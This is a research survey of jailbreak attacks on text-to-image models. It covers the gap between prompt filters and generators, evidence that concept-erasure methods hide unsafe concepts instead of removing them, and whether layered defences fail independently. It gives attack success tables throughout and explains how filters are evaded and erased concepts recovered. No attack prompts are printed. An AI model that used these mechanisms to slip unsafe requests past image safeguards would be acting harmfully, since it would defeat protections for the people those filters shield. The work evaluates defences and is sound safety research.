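Li and colleagues give the idea of concealment a more precise form in *Mind the Gap*. They write $A_M(x,c)$ for how recognisable a concept $c$ is in prompt $x$ to a component $M$, which can be the filter $F$ or the generator $G$. A change from $x$ to $x'$ is useful to the attacker if

$$A_F(x',c)\ll A_F(x,c)\quad\text{and}\quad A_G(x',c)\approx A_G(x,c)$$

The concept becomes much harder for the filter to recognise, but the generator still recognises it about as well. This is possible because of a mismatch between the two, which Li and colleagues call the filter-generator discrepancy.

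Part of the difference comes from tokenisers, which split text into units before a model processes it. Some tokenisers discard a string that they can't match to their vocabulary, while CLIP's breaks it into smaller units and keeps them. A generator that uses CLIP can therefore retain information that the filter has lost. Li and colleagues tested this by comparing prompt changes that made a classifier's tokeniser lose a sensitive word with similar changes that didn't. The changes that lost the word turned an unsafe verdict into a safe one 63.3% of the time, compared with 6.4% for the others.

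The encoders also differ. A language-model filter's output depends on how the words in a sentence relate to one another, but CLIP's encoder depends much more on which words are present than on how they combine. Changing the sentence structure can therefore change whether the filter blocks a prompt while leaving the picture nearly the same. The encoders differ partly because developers train filters to separate acceptable requests from unacceptable ones, while OpenAI trained CLIP to match captions with pictures.

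Nobody can measure $A_F$ or $A_G$ directly, so Li and colleagues estimate the first with risk scores from public filters and the second with the CLIP similarity between the old and new prompts. They acknowledge that the second estimate is rough, because the concept can still be lost during cross-attention or denoising before it appears in a picture.

Their formula concerns filters, but it can be extended to removal methods. Let $G'$ be a generator that a removal method has altered. If the method works, $A_{G'}(x,c)$ is already low for a plain request, and the attacker has to raise it:

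$$A_{G'}(x',c)>A_{G'}(x,c)$$

This condition does not require $A_F$ to rise too. The filter and the altered generator apply different functions to the prompt, so a prompt could be hard for the filter to recognise and still evoke the concept in the generator. Concealing the concept therefore only tends to conflict with evoking it, and the strength of the conflict depends on how much the two components respond to the same features.

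This suggests that a filter that uses the generator's own encoding should be harder to get around, because the two are less likely to represent a prompt differently. Cao and colleagues' results fit that prediction, with all seven attacks scoring lower against GuardT2I than against either the word list or the text classifier. This doesn't seem to be simply because GuardT2I refuses more prompts. In Wang and colleagues' separate test, it flagged 7.79% of harmless captions, compared with 35.34% for the text classifier.

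Sharing an encoder doesn't entirely remove the discrepancy. *SafeGuider* (2025) found that in Stable Diffusion 1.4's encoder, the marker at the end of a prompt gathers information from all the words before it, in both ordinary and attack prompts. A defender can therefore check that marker's vector alone. But Wang and colleagues argue that the unsafe part of the vector may be mixed with the rest of the prompt by the final layer. In their test, Latent Guard, which filters prompts using the encoder's final output, caught only 59.22% of Ring-A-Bell's prompts, even though Ring-A-Bell uses a CLIP text encoder to strengthen the unsafe concept.

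Wang and colleagues' filter, AEIOU, checks the encoder's intermediate calculations before they are combined. A version trained without any attack prompts still caught at least 98% of the prompts from each of five attacks, so the unsafe meaning was evidently still present in the encoder, whatever the wording. The developers ran these tests themselves, using prompts from other researchers' attacks. The results show how much this type of filter could detect, but they are much weaker evidence of how well it would work against an attacker trying to evade it.

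### One filter with three generators

If filters alone decided whether attacks transfer, changing the generator behind a filter would make little difference. Li and colleagues tested 150 prompts from each attack against two filters, a DistilBERT text classifier and ShieldGemma, and sent the accepted prompts to three versions of Stable Diffusion (1.5, 3.5 and SDXL). A prompt filter checks only the text, so each attack's pass rate is the same for all three generators.

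The table gives the percentage of prompts that passed the filter and the percentage that succeeded with a single image on each generator, as judged by a detector called MHSC. FGD-Jail is Li and colleagues' own attack, so its lead over the others matters less here than how its results vary between generators.

| Filter | Attack | Passed filter | SD 1.5 | SD 3.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classifier | FGD-Jail | 75.33 | 42.67 | 25.33 | 18.67 |
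| Text classifier | PGJ | 60.67 | 22.00 | 20.67 | 16.67 |
| Text classifier | DACA | 34.00 | 2.00 | 6.67 | 4.00 |
| ShieldGemma | FGD-Jail | 49.33 | 26.00 | 15.33 | 13.33 |
| ShieldGemma | MMA-Diffusion | 32.00 | 30.00 | 7.33 | 12.67 |
| ShieldGemma | PGJ | 37.33 | 14.67 | 12.67 | 10.67 |
| ShieldGemma | DACA | 59.33 | 8.67 | 10.67 | 8.67 |

The text classifier accepted 113 of FGD-Jail's 150 prompts. Of those 113, 64 produced an unsafe picture on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 38 on version 3.5 and 28 on SDXL. The filter made the same decisions in each case, so the differences come partly from the generator and partly from random variation and any errors by the judge.

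The order of the two newer models depends on the judge. When the Q16 detector replaced MHSC, FGD-Jail scored 44.00% on Stable Diffusion 1.5, 24.00% on version 3.5 and 30.00% on SDXL, which puts SDXL ahead of version 3.5. The order also reverses in ShieldGemma's results, though by a much smaller margin. Only Stable Diffusion 1.5's position looks reliable, since it comes first for FGD-Jail with both filters and both judges.

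Changing the generator affects some attacks much more than others. Of the 48 MMA-Diffusion prompts that ShieldGemma accepted, 45 succeeded on Stable Diffusion 1.5 but only 11 on version 3.5. The success rate of PGJ, which rewords requests through visual resemblance, fell much less, and DACA did slightly better on version 3.5 than on 1.5. MMA-Diffusion optimises its prompts against the internal representations of a text encoder, which would explain why its success rate fell the most. Greater safety in the newer generators would not by itself explain these results, because it should have made every attack less successful, including DACA.

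These three generators differ in design and training as well as in how readily they produce unsafe content. None of them has a removal method, so the comparison can't show that removal methods in particular require a stronger prompt.

### Attacks that work against both kinds of defence

Running the same attacks against a filter and a removal method tests this more directly. Given their objectives, SneakyPrompt should do better against the filter and P4D against the removal method, while FLIRT's objective favours neither. Cao and colleagues tested all three on several subjects. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that succeeded against the filter, GuardT2I, followed by the percentage against the removal method, SLD-strong.

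| Subject | SneakyPrompt | P4D-K | FLIRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity | 13.44 / 20.60 | 10.88 / 29.93 | 25.69 / 41.93 |
| Violence | 44.33 / 11.11 | 4.67 / 18.11 | 35.56 / 28.33 |
| Politicians | 15.67 / 2.89 | 0.00 / 7.11 | 6.11 / 9.44 |
| Trademarks | 20.11 / 11.22 | 0.00 / 2.00 | 5.00 / 5.56 |

The results for P4D-K are as expected on all four subjects, and those for SneakyPrompt are as expected on all but nudity. A difference in strength alone would less easily produce this pattern, because SLD-strong is the harder defence to beat for one attack and the easier one for the other. Cao and colleagues also tested discrimination, but they counted pictures of people with darker skin as successes, which is a poor measure of discriminatory content.

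The explanation fits Ring-A-Bell, the attack that inspired it, less well outside nudity. For violence, Ring-A-Bell scored 0.22% against the filter GuardT2I and only 3.56% against the removal method SLD-strong. The explanation predicts the failure against the filter, but it also predicts that strengthening the concept would work against the removal method.

FLIRT does moderately well against both filters and removal methods. This is consistent with the explanation because FLIRT runs a new search against each target, so its prompts for GuardT2I needn't resemble its prompts for SLD-strong. Its results show that one method can work against both kinds of defence, but not whether a single prompt can, which is what matters when an attacker reuses a finished prompt on another system.

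FLIRT may also avoid some of the conflict by changing the subject of the picture. Cao and colleagues used a distance called FID to compare each attack's pictures with those the original prompts produce on an unprotected model. A higher FID means the pictures are less alike. In the nudity test, FLIRT's FID was 81.13 against SLD-strong but 111.71 against the word list and 151.89 against GuardT2I. An attacker who doesn't need to keep the original scene has more ways to get something unsafe past a filter. However, the size of the change is uncertain, because FLIRT works on groups of five prompts and so probably produced fewer pictures, and small samples raise FID.

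*Jailbreaking Text-to-Image Models Through Cracks* (2026) offers a competing account, in which feedback from the target matters most. Against a text classifier, Ring-A-Bell succeeded 5.30% of the time on I2P prompts and DACA 3.60%, while the paper's own attack, which revises its prompts repeatedly, stayed above 90%. DACA's failure is hard to reconcile with the conflict explanation, because DACA rewords requests specifically to get them past filters. But feedback from the target can't be essential, since FGD-Jail got most of its prompts past a classifier using only public filters as stand-ins for it. An attack on a filter seems to need some information about how such filters classify prompts, whether from the target or from a similar filter.

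*MacPrompt* (2026) is the clearest counterexample. Its attack was trained only against Stable Diffusion's safety filter, but in a test on forbidden objects its prompts also succeeded against removal methods without adjustment. Cao and colleagues' filter-trained attacker similarly kept some of its success on SLD-strong. Evidently, a prompt can sometimes conceal a concept from a filter and still evoke it in the generator. These results also raise the question of whether removal methods fully remove a concept, because a prompt designed only to get past a filter shouldn't be able to bring back a concept that the generator has really lost.

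## Second explanation: many models hide an unsafe concept without losing it

A removal method can stop a model from drawing nudity on request but leave it able to draw nudity, because the method may only weaken the link between the concept and the words people normally use for it. An attack then has to find another input that triggers the concept. If several defences leave the same concept in place, an input that triggers it in one protected model has a fair chance of triggering it in another. This would explain why Cao and colleagues' trained attackers kept most of their success when moving between Safe Latent Diffusion and an aligned model, although the two defences work differently, and why *MacPrompt*'s filter-trained prompts worked against removal methods.

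### What each defence changes

Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD) leaves the network's weights alone. As Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024) note in *AlignGuard*, it uses classifier-free guidance to steer the picture away from unwanted content. Besides the usual two noise estimates at each step, the network makes a third, with a text $u$ that describes unsafe content. SLD then subtracts some of the pull towards $u$ from the pull of the prompt. In simplified form, the guided estimate is

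$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon(z_t,c)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing)-\mu\,(\epsilon(z_t,u)-\epsilon(z_t,\varnothing))\big]$$

where $\mu$ sets how much to subtract, and is larger at SLD's stronger settings. In the earlier example of guidance, estimates of 0.20 with the empty prompt and 0.30 with the user's prompt gave 0.95 at $\alpha=7.5$. If the estimate with the unsafe text is 0.28 and $\mu=1$, the prompt's pull shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, and the guided estimate is only 0.20 + 7.5 × 0.02 = 0.35.

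SLD hides a concept by design, since anyone who has the weights can skip the subtraction and get the original model back. A prompt can defeat it by steering so strongly towards the concept that the subtraction doesn't fully cancel the effect, which may be why Ring-A-Bell did so well against SLD. A prompt might also evoke the concept in a way that $u$ doesn't cover.

ESD does change the weights. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) set out its training target in *Defensive Unlearning with Adversarial Training for Robust Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*. Let $\theta_0$ be the original network, $\theta$ the one in training and $c_e$ the name of the concept to erase. The target for the new network's estimate, when the prompt is $c_e$, is

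$$\epsilon_{\text{target}}=\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,\varnothing)]$$

and the loss is the average squared distance from it:

$$\ell_{\text{ESD}}(\theta,c_e)=\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_e)-\epsilon_{\text{target}}\big\|_2^2$$

ESD's training target is the guidance formula with a negative scale, $-\eta$ in place of $\alpha$. If the concept's name used to move an estimate from 0.20 to 0.30, then at $\eta=1$ ESD trains the network to output 0.10 when given that name. Ordinary guidance then multiplies a difference of −0.10, which moves the picture away from the concept.

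This loss covers only the network's response to $c_e$. It doesn't require the network to respond differently to other inputs that produced the same content before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning may well change the response to some of those inputs too, but the loss won't show whether it missed others.

AdvUnlearn, Zhang and colleagues' own method, tries to close that gap by looking for the missed inputs during training. The idea comes from adversarial training of image classifiers, which is a min-max problem: an attacker picks the input that maximises the defender's loss, and the defender adjusts the model to minimise the loss on that input. AdvUnlearn loosens this by giving the attacker a loss of its own, which makes the problem bi-level:

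$$\min_\theta\ \ell_u(\theta,c^*)\quad\text{where}\quad c^*=\arg\min_{c'\ \text{near}\ c_e}\ \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c')-\epsilon_{\theta_0}(z_t,c_e)\big\|_2^2$$

The attacker looks for an altered prompt $c'$ that makes the protected model's noise estimates match those the original model gave for the forbidden concept. The defender then applies the erasing loss to that prompt instead of the concept's plain name, and these two steps alternate. The defender's loss $\ell_u$ has a second term, which penalises any change in the model's response to 243 harmless prompts. Picture quality fell sharply without that term.

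Zhang and colleagues also moved the training from the denoising network to the text encoder, where it worked much better. Standard AdvUnlearn therefore leaves the part of the model that forms the picture unchanged. Transplanting the altered encoder into other models also reduced attack success, from 95.74% to 16.20% on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and from 90.14% to 61.27% on DreamShaper, a less similar model. Since the defence can be transplanted in this way, it must work mainly on the connection between words and pictures.

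SafetyDPO, which Liu and colleagues now call AlignGuard, trains on pairs of pictures. For each of 723 harmful concepts, a language model writes unsafe prompts and, for each one, a safe version that changes as little else as possible. The image model draws both. Training then treats the safe picture $x^+$ as preferred and the unsafe picture $x^-$ as rejected, using a loss called direct preference optimisation. Let $d(x,p)$ be the new model's error in predicting the noise added to picture $x$ under prompt $p$, minus the original model's error on the same task. The loss is

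$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\log\sigma\big(-\beta\,[d(x^+,p)-d(x^-,p)]\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and $\beta$ is a constant. The loss falls as the model gets better at the safe picture relative to the unsafe one. SafetyDPO applies it twice, once with the unsafe prompt and once with the safe prompt, so that the model learns to ignore the unsafe part of a request without losing its grip on ordinary ones.

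Because the loss depends on a comparison, a model can do well on it while keeping some ability to draw the rejected picture. In *Push–Pull Attentional Anchoring for Diffusion Concept Erasure*, Chatthee, Sompong and colleagues (2026) make a related criticism of DUO, another preference-based method. They argue that DUO acts on low-level visual structure and can degrade a picture without changing its meaning. Their own method only matched DUO at erasing nudity, so the criticism may matter less for nudity than for other concepts.

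### Filtering the training data

Cao and colleagues label SafetyDPO "safety-aligned", along with Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, but the protections differ. SafetyDPO uses preference training, which discourages a model from drawing a concept it can already draw. For Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3, Stability AI filtered explicit pictures out of the training data. Filtering is supposed to prevent the model from learning the concept at all, which would leave nothing to hide.

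Training data is hard to filter thoroughly. Liu and colleagues note that large models train on vast collections of web pictures, such as LAION-5B, which still contain unsafe and illegal material after filtering. Han, Yang and colleagues (2024) add in *Probing Unlearned Diffusion Models* that no detector finds every inappropriate picture and that retraining a model from scratch takes a lot of computing.

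The two filtered models evidently still had the concept, since RPG-RT got nudity from both in more than 97% of images.

This complicates the result that the hidden-concept explanation is meant to cover. The aligned model in Cao and colleagues' transfer test was one of these filtered versions, not SafetyDPO. An attacker trained to get nudity out of SLD may have done well there because the filtered model had little protection against a forceful request, whether or not the concept was hidden. The concept still had to be present for the attack to work, but Cao and colleagues didn't move attackers between SLD and a preference-trained model, so the test doesn't show that the two methods share a weakness.

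### Attacks that carried between removal methods

Han and colleagues provided more direct evidence in 2024, though newer methods have since overtaken the ones they tested. They applied four removal methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4: ESD; UCE, which edits the cross-attention weights directly with a formula; Concept Ablation (CA), which redirects the concept to a broader one; and Forget-Me-Not (FMN), which reduces the network's attention to the concept. They then tested whether an attack developed without access to a protected model could restore the concept in all four.

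Han and colleagues' attack needs the original, unprotected model and some pictures of the concept. It produces a vector that replaces a word in the prompt and is meant to evoke the concept even after a stand-in model has been trained not to respond to more obvious vectors. They reasoned that removal methods mostly train on the concept's name, so they suppress inputs close to that name and miss those further away.

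For comparison, they ran an earlier white-box attack that learns its vector from one protected model, and tried each vector on the other three. The table gives the percentage of images in which NudeNet found nudity.

| Removal method attacked | No attack | Vector learned from FMN | Vector learned from CA | Han and colleagues' vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 0.0 | 1.5 | 5.2 | 41.8 |
| ESD | 10.4 | 34.3 | 67.2 | 72.4 |
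| FMN | 56.0 | 70.9 | 76.1 | 87.3 |
| CA | 2.2 | 19.4 | 64.9 | 58.2 |

The last column supports the explanation. A vector found on the original model, without knowledge of the defence, brought nudity back in all four cases. FMN is weak evidence because it had failed to suppress nudity in more than half of images before any attack. UCE is much stronger evidence because it had suppressed nudity completely. The same attack also restored recognisable people. After erasure, ordinary prompts for Brad Pitt produced his likeness in at most 0.5% of images, while the attack produced it in 81.5% to 97.0%, depending on the removal method.

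But an attack can fail to transfer even when the target model retains the concept. The vector learned from CA did slightly better on ESD than on CA itself, but almost completely failed on UCE. With Barack Obama as the concept, the vector learned from FMN worked on CA 47% of the time, while the vector learned from CA never worked on FMN. All of these models came from the same original and, to judge by the last column for each concept, could still draw what they had supposedly lost. The methods must therefore differ in which routes to the concept they blocked.

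Han and colleagues' attack also relies on giving the model a vector, which most attackers can't do because a website's prompt box accepts only text. Ring-A-Bell, which produces ordinary text, restored nudity in 51.1% of images from CA and 31.9% from ESD, but in none from UCE. A model can therefore retain a concept that a particular prompt attack fails to recover.

### Newer evidence that erased concepts remain

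In *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?*, Lu, Kriplani and colleagues (2025) distinguish two ways a removal method might work. Guidance-based avoidance steers the model away from a concept it can still draw, while destruction-based removal makes the concept itself unlikely under any guidance. They tested seven methods with several kinds of probe, on ten objects and three art styles but not nudity.

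The table shows the percentage of images in which a classifier recognised the erased concept. The altered prompts come from a white-box attack that searches for words that restore the concept. For the partly drawn picture, the original model completes the first 10 of 50 steps and the edited model does the rest. For extra noise, the researchers leave the prompt unchanged, add randomness while the picture forms, and keep the best of several tries. The last column shows accuracy on unrelated concepts, where higher is better.

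| Method | Plain prompt | Altered prompt | Learned vector | Partly drawn picture | Extra noise | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4 | 26.8 | 71.2 | 62.1 | 21.9 | 75.0 |
| ESD-x | 3.6 | 21.0 | 65.9 | 54.8 | 30.7 | 71.3 |
| ESD-u | 1.0 | 16.6 | 31.8 | 36.9 | 27.7 | 70.4 |
| RECE | 4.0 | 7.2 | 58.2 | 45.4 | 13.0 | 71.7 |
| Task vector | 2.2 | 10.3 | 6.2 | 6.1 | 11.0 | 60.4 |
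| STEREO | 0.0 | 3.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 1.1 | 52.8 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6 | 6.5 | 0.6 | 3.2 | 2.7 | 52.2 |

ESD-x is the version of ESD that changes only the cross-attention layers. RECE repeats UCE-style edits against inputs that bring the concept back. Gradient ascent trains the model to get worse at the concept. The task-vector method trains a copy of the model to get better at it, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. STEREO searches for adversarial prompts and trains the model against them.

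All seven methods appeared to work when tested with plain prompts. RECE also looked strong against altered prompts, which restored the concept only 7.2% of the time, but a learned vector restored it 58.2% of the time. RECE and gradient ascent would have looked similar in a test limited to prompts, but the other probes show that they are very different.

The noise results are particularly informative because the researchers gave the model no new description of the concept. An ordinary random sampler, with no extra noise, also produced the erased concept in 20.38% of images from ESD-x and 16.85% from UCE. Lu and colleagues say that the standard deterministic sampler produces it close to 0% of the time. Their mathematical argument for why noise should help assumes that some trace of the concept remains, so the evidence for that trace comes from the measurements.

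*Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (2024) reached a similar conclusion by examining the noise from which a model starts an image. If a model has lost a concept, no likely starting noise should lead it to a good picture of that concept. Across many removal methods, such noise still existed. The noise must be likely because a sufficiently strange starting point might make a model reproduce almost anything.

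Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?* to examine the network's internal activity. This tool breaks the activity into many features, only a few of which are active at once. They found features that responded to a concept in the original model and responded less after erasure. Then they added the original pattern back while the edited model was generating an image, without changing its weights or the prompt.

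Testing six erasure methods on thirteen concepts gave 78 combinations, and 67 of them had enough cleanly suppressed images to test. By the researchers' threshold, the added pattern restored the concept in 40 of the 67. For nudity, it worked on 59% of test images with UCE and 77% with a method called MACE, compared with 5% and 0% for random patterns of matching size. The added pattern restored objects and nudity in 26 of 28 combinations, but art styles and copyrighted subjects in only 14 of 39.

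Those figures are probably too high. Shi and colleagues call the results exploratory because they ran two versions of the test on each combination, reported the more successful one, and had seen some of the test results while designing the method. When they fixed the procedure in advance and made new images of cats with UCE, the pattern worked on 7 of 48 (15%), down from 76% for the same combination in the exploratory test. Random patterns worked on 0 of 48. On FLUX, a newer model, with a different erasure method, the pattern did barely better than random ones, at 11 of 48 against 8 of 48.

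Further training can also bring concepts back. *Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) retrained six edited models on pictures in Van Gogh's style, using small add-on weights and leaving the edited weights fixed. After 100 steps, four of the methods, including ESD and UCE, suppressed the style in only 1.5% to 18.5% of images. Suppression fell from 99% to zero with CeFlune, the paper's own method. AdvUnlearn held up far better, with suppression falling from 92% to 72.5%.

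Retraining can also restore an erased concept by accident. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Your Unlearning Gives You Away*, cite several studies in which erased concepts resurfaced after harmless fine-tuning. In their own experiments, they could identify which concepts a developer had targeted by comparing the model's weights before and after erasure, without generating any images. Many of the edits leave a recognisable mark in the layers that process the text, as one would expect if the edit mainly breaks a connection to words. But the method doesn't test whether the concept survived the edit.

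### What stronger removal costs

The results for gradient ascent, the task-vector method and STEREO are the strongest evidence against the hidden-concept explanation, or at least against applying it to every model. Learned vectors recovered the concept 71.2% of the time after erasure with UCE, but only 0.6% of the time after erasure with gradient ascent. Developers can make erasure harder to reverse, so recovery after older methods is weak evidence of what the best current ones leave behind.

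But the same three methods did worst on unrelated concepts. Accuracy was 52.2% with gradient ascent and 52.8% with STEREO, compared with 75.0% with UCE. Some of their resistance could come from general damage, since a model that draws everything less well will also draw a recovered concept less well. However, a drop of about 23 percentage points on unrelated concepts can't account for a drop of about 70 points on the erased one.

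Zhang and colleagues measured the trade-off between attack resistance and image quality when removing nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Attack success below is the share of test prompts on which a white-box prompt attack restored nudity. FID compares the model's pictures for 10,000 ordinary captions with real photographs, and a lower score means a closer match.

| Method | Part changed | Attack success (%) | FID |
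|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 16.70 |
| ESD | Denoising network | 73.24 | 18.18 |
| ESD with adversarial training | Denoising network | 43.48 | 26.48 |
| ESD | Text encoder | 3.52 | 59.10 |
| AdvUnlearn | Denoising network | 64.79 | 19.88 |
| AdvUnlearn | Text encoder | 21.13 | 19.34 |

Applying ESD to the text encoder nearly eliminated successful attacks but ruined the pictures. AdvUnlearn was less resistant but kept picture quality close to the original, although its pictures also matched their captions less well. The loss of quality depends heavily on the concept. When AdvUnlearn erased Van Gogh's style, FID rose only from 16.70 to 16.96, and attacks succeeded 2% of the time. The full search for adversarial prompts also makes training slow, at 78.57 seconds per step. A one-step version reduced this to 12.13 seconds, but attack success rose to 28.87%.

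Damage to concepts close to the erased one may not show up in an average over ordinary captions. Chatthee and colleagues found that existing methods often preserve general subjects but harm closely related ones, such as Will Smith when the target is Barack Obama. Bui, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, blame the common practice of redirecting every erased concept to the same generic replacement. They instead choose a replacement to suit each concept, and report less harm to other concepts. How much harm is acceptable is only partly a technical question. Lu and colleagues ask whether erasing Van Gogh should also erase Edvard Munch, and for nudity the equivalent might be whether to erase medical illustration or classical sculpture.

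Liu and colleagues say that earlier removal methods all degrade a model once they erase more than about 100 concepts. They therefore argue for SafetyDPO, which uses preference training to remove 723. A competing paper, *SafeCtrl* (2025), objects that SafetyDPO changes the whole model, so it can alter safe parts of a picture.

### Absent or hard to reach

If a probe supplies a concept, recovering that concept doesn't show that the model still had it, and probes differ greatly in how much they supply. Retraining on Van Gogh pictures supplies the style directly, and a model that had never seen Van Gogh would presumably learn something from them too. A partly drawn picture from the original model already contains traces of the subject. Shi and colleagues injected patterns taken from the original model, and these could produce the concept even when the prompt didn't mention it. They accept that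 the edited model might have been building the concept from those patterns, and leave open how much it had retained.

Learned vectors are a less obvious case. Zhang and colleagues point out that the technique behind them was designed to teach a model objects that were absent from its training data, so a vector fitted to the edited model could itself supply part of the concept. Han and colleagues' vectors are somewhat better evidence because they were never fitted to the edited models, but they too came from pictures of the concept.

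The strongest evidence that a concept remains in a model comes from tests that add no information about it, such as random sampling with an unchanged prompt or harmless fine-tuning on unrelated pictures. If the concept of a church has been erased and the model draws one again after either test, it must have kept most of what it needed to do so. Text prompts that bring the concept back are nearly as strong evidence, because a short string of words can't carry much visual detail.

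Failure to recover a concept is harder to interpret, because a model can resist recovery while still containing the concept. AdvUnlearn resisted retraining better than any other method in the Van Gogh test, but in its standard form it changes only the text encoder. The denoising network that drew Van Gogh's style before is unchanged, and anyone with the weights could put the original encoder back. AdvUnlearn resists retraining because it thoroughly breaks the connection between words and the style, though learned vectors still get past it more often than prompts do.

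If no prompt can produce a concept, it is effectively absent for a person who can only type prompts. But researchers can test only the prompts they think of, and a better search may find one that earlier searches missed. Whether the concept is hidden or absent matters a great deal for someone who has downloaded the weights.

A proper test of whether an edited model has lost a concept would need a comparison model trained from the start without it. Researchers could run the same probes on both models. Anything the comparison model appeared to "recover" would have come from the probe, so only recovery beyond that level would be evidence that the edited model had kept some of the concept. Han, Lu and Shi and their colleagues all compared edited models with the originals, which had learned the concept in full. Stable Diffusion 2.1 and 3 can't serve as the comparison model for nudity, because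 they evidently still learned to draw it from their filtered training data.

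## Third explanation: layers of defence block what one layer lets through

Against combined defences, a single prompt may have to pass a prompt filter, get a safer generator to produce unsafe content, and result in a picture that passes an image filter. If changes that help against one type of defence often hurt against another, few prompts will do all three. An attack could therefore beat each defence separately and still fail against the combination, which would explain why attacks that succeed on open models with a single defence often fail on commercial services.

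An attacker also has less control over some layers than others. *GhostPrompt* (2025) argues that changing the prompt has only a limited effect on an image filter, because the filter checks pixels. However, RPG-RT, which changes only prompts, still got 43.16% of its images past Stable Diffusion's built-in filter.

### Two combinations and seven attacks

Cao and colleagues tested two combined defences against attempts to generate nudity. One ran Stable Diffusion's built-in image filter after SLD-strong, the removal method that steers images away from unsafe content. The other added a text classifier before both. Against all three layers, the six earlier attacks succeeded on 0% to 5.67% of images, and RPG-RT succeeded on 13.89%.

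The combination cut every attack's success rate to less than 40% of its rate against whichever of the three defences stopped it best alone. For FLIRT, the best single defence was the built-in filter, and the combination reduced the attack's success rate from 14.91% to 5.67%.

Combining defences clearly helped in this test. But a second layer would usually stop some of the attacks that got past the first, even if the two layers' weaknesses were unrelated. The low success rates alone therefore don't show that evading one layer makes it harder to evade the other. To test that, we need to know how often attacks would succeed if the layers failed independently.

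### What independent layers would let through

Take a removal method followed by an image filter. For prompt $i$, let $a_i$ be the chance that the altered generator draws an unsafe picture, and $b_i$ the chance that the filter accepts such a picture. Over $n$ prompts, the success rate against both is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i b_i=\bar a\,\bar b+\operatorname{Cov}(a,b)$$

where $\bar a$ and $\bar b$ are averages. The covariance is positive if prompts that beat one layer tend to beat the other, and negative if they tend to fail against it. If it is zero, the combined rate is simply the product of the averages.

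Suppose each of two layers always fails on half the prompts and never fails on the rest. Multiplying their failure rates gives an attack success rate of 25%, but the actual rate is 50% if both layers fail on the same half and zero if they fail on opposite halves. The conflict explanation predicts a negative covariance between the layers' failures, while the claim that layers share weaknesses predicts a positive one.

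The built-in filter and SLD-strong seem to block Ring-A-Bell roughly independently. Its success rates were 3.01% against the filter and 72.46% against SLD-strong, so its expected rate against two independent defences is about 2.2% (3.01% × 72.46%). Its actual rate against both was 2.11%. P4D-K got past both much more often than it would if the defences worked independently. Its separate rates were 14.39% and 29.93%, which multiply to about 4.3%, but it succeeded against both on 14.11% of images.

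This product is too low, however, because it counts the difficulty of drawing nudity twice. P4D-K's 14.39% against the filter isn't the share of unsafe pictures that the filter accepted. It is the share of all pictures that were both unsafe and accepted, so it already includes the chance that ordinary Stable Diffusion draws nudity from the prompt. Call that chance $g$. If $f$ is the success rate against the filter alone and $s$ the rate against SLD-strong alone, the independent estimate should be

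$$\frac{f\,s}{g}$$

Cao and colleagues don't report $g$, but their image-classifier test gives a lower limit. P4D-K got nudity past that classifier in 64.88% of images from the same Stable Diffusion 1.4 generator, so the generator must have drawn nudity at least that often. Dividing 4.3% by 0.6488 gives 6.6%, which is the most that independent layers should have let through if P4D-K's prompts for the different systems were about equally good at producing nudity.

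The table gives the same calculation for every attack, followed by the measured rates. All figures are percentages of images.

| Attack | Simple product | Highest independent estimate | Filter and SLD-strong | Text classifier added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMA-Diffusion | 3.7 | 6.6 | 10.33 | 1.33 |
| P4D-K | 4.3 | 6.6 | 14.11 | 3.78 |
| P4D-N | 4.4 | 7.6 | 13.56 | 3.56 |
| SneakyPrompt | 3.0 | 5.9 | 14.56 | 4.78 |
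| Ring-A-Bell | 2.2 | 2.7 | 2.11 | 0.00 |
| FLIRT | 6.3 | 12.5 | 12.78 | 5.67 |
| RPG-RT | 33.2 | 38.5 | 34.17 | 13.89 |

Five attacks succeeded more often against the filter and SLD-strong together than they would have if the two layers worked independently, though FLIRT only barely did. For P4D-K and SneakyPrompt, the combined rate was more than twice the highest estimate for independent layers. SLD-strong seems to have added almost nothing to the filter against these two attacks. P4D-K's success rate fell from 14.39% against the filter alone to 14.11% against both, and SneakyPrompt's rose slightly, from 14.39% to 14.56%.

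### Fewer prompts, and newly searched ones

The rise in SneakyPrompt's success raises the possibility that the tests may not have used the same prompts. The main nudity test had 95 prompts with 30 images each, or 2,850 images. Eight of the fourteen combined rates don't match any whole number of successes out of 2,850. MMA-Diffusion's 10.33%, for instance, falls between 294 successes (10.32%) and 295 (10.35%). All the combined rates except RPG-RT's 34.17% match a whole number of successes out of 900, which would be 30 prompts with 30 images each.

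Cao and colleagues don't state how many prompts they used to test combined defences, but they used 30 for each of their other subjects, such as violence. Ring-A-Bell's average perplexity was 5946.73 in both combined tests and 7306.63 on most single defences. The combined tests therefore probably used a smaller set of prompts. If those prompts were easier, attacks could succeed more often than the independent estimate even if the layers failed independently.

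With 30 prompts, one prompt that always works adds 3.3 percentage points to the success rate. Ring-A-Bell's 2.11% would be 19 images, which could all have come from a single prompt, so its close match with the independent estimate may be luck.

Most of the attacks also ran a new search against the combined system. SneakyPrompt, FLIRT and RPG-RT use the target's responses, and P4D uses its weights, so the prompts they found for two layers may differ from those they found for either layer alone. The covariance formula assumes fixed prompts. A search guided by the effect of both layers may find prompts that get past both, even if such prompts are rare. Ring-A-Bell doesn't use feedback from the target, which could be why it came closer to the simple product than P4D-K did.

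Comparing the two combinations with each other avoids the first of these problems, because both appear to use the same smaller set of prompts. Adding the text classifier reduced the earlier attacks' success by 56% to 100%, and RPG-RT's by 59%. This third layer made a real difference, whereas SLD-strong did not for some of the attacks.

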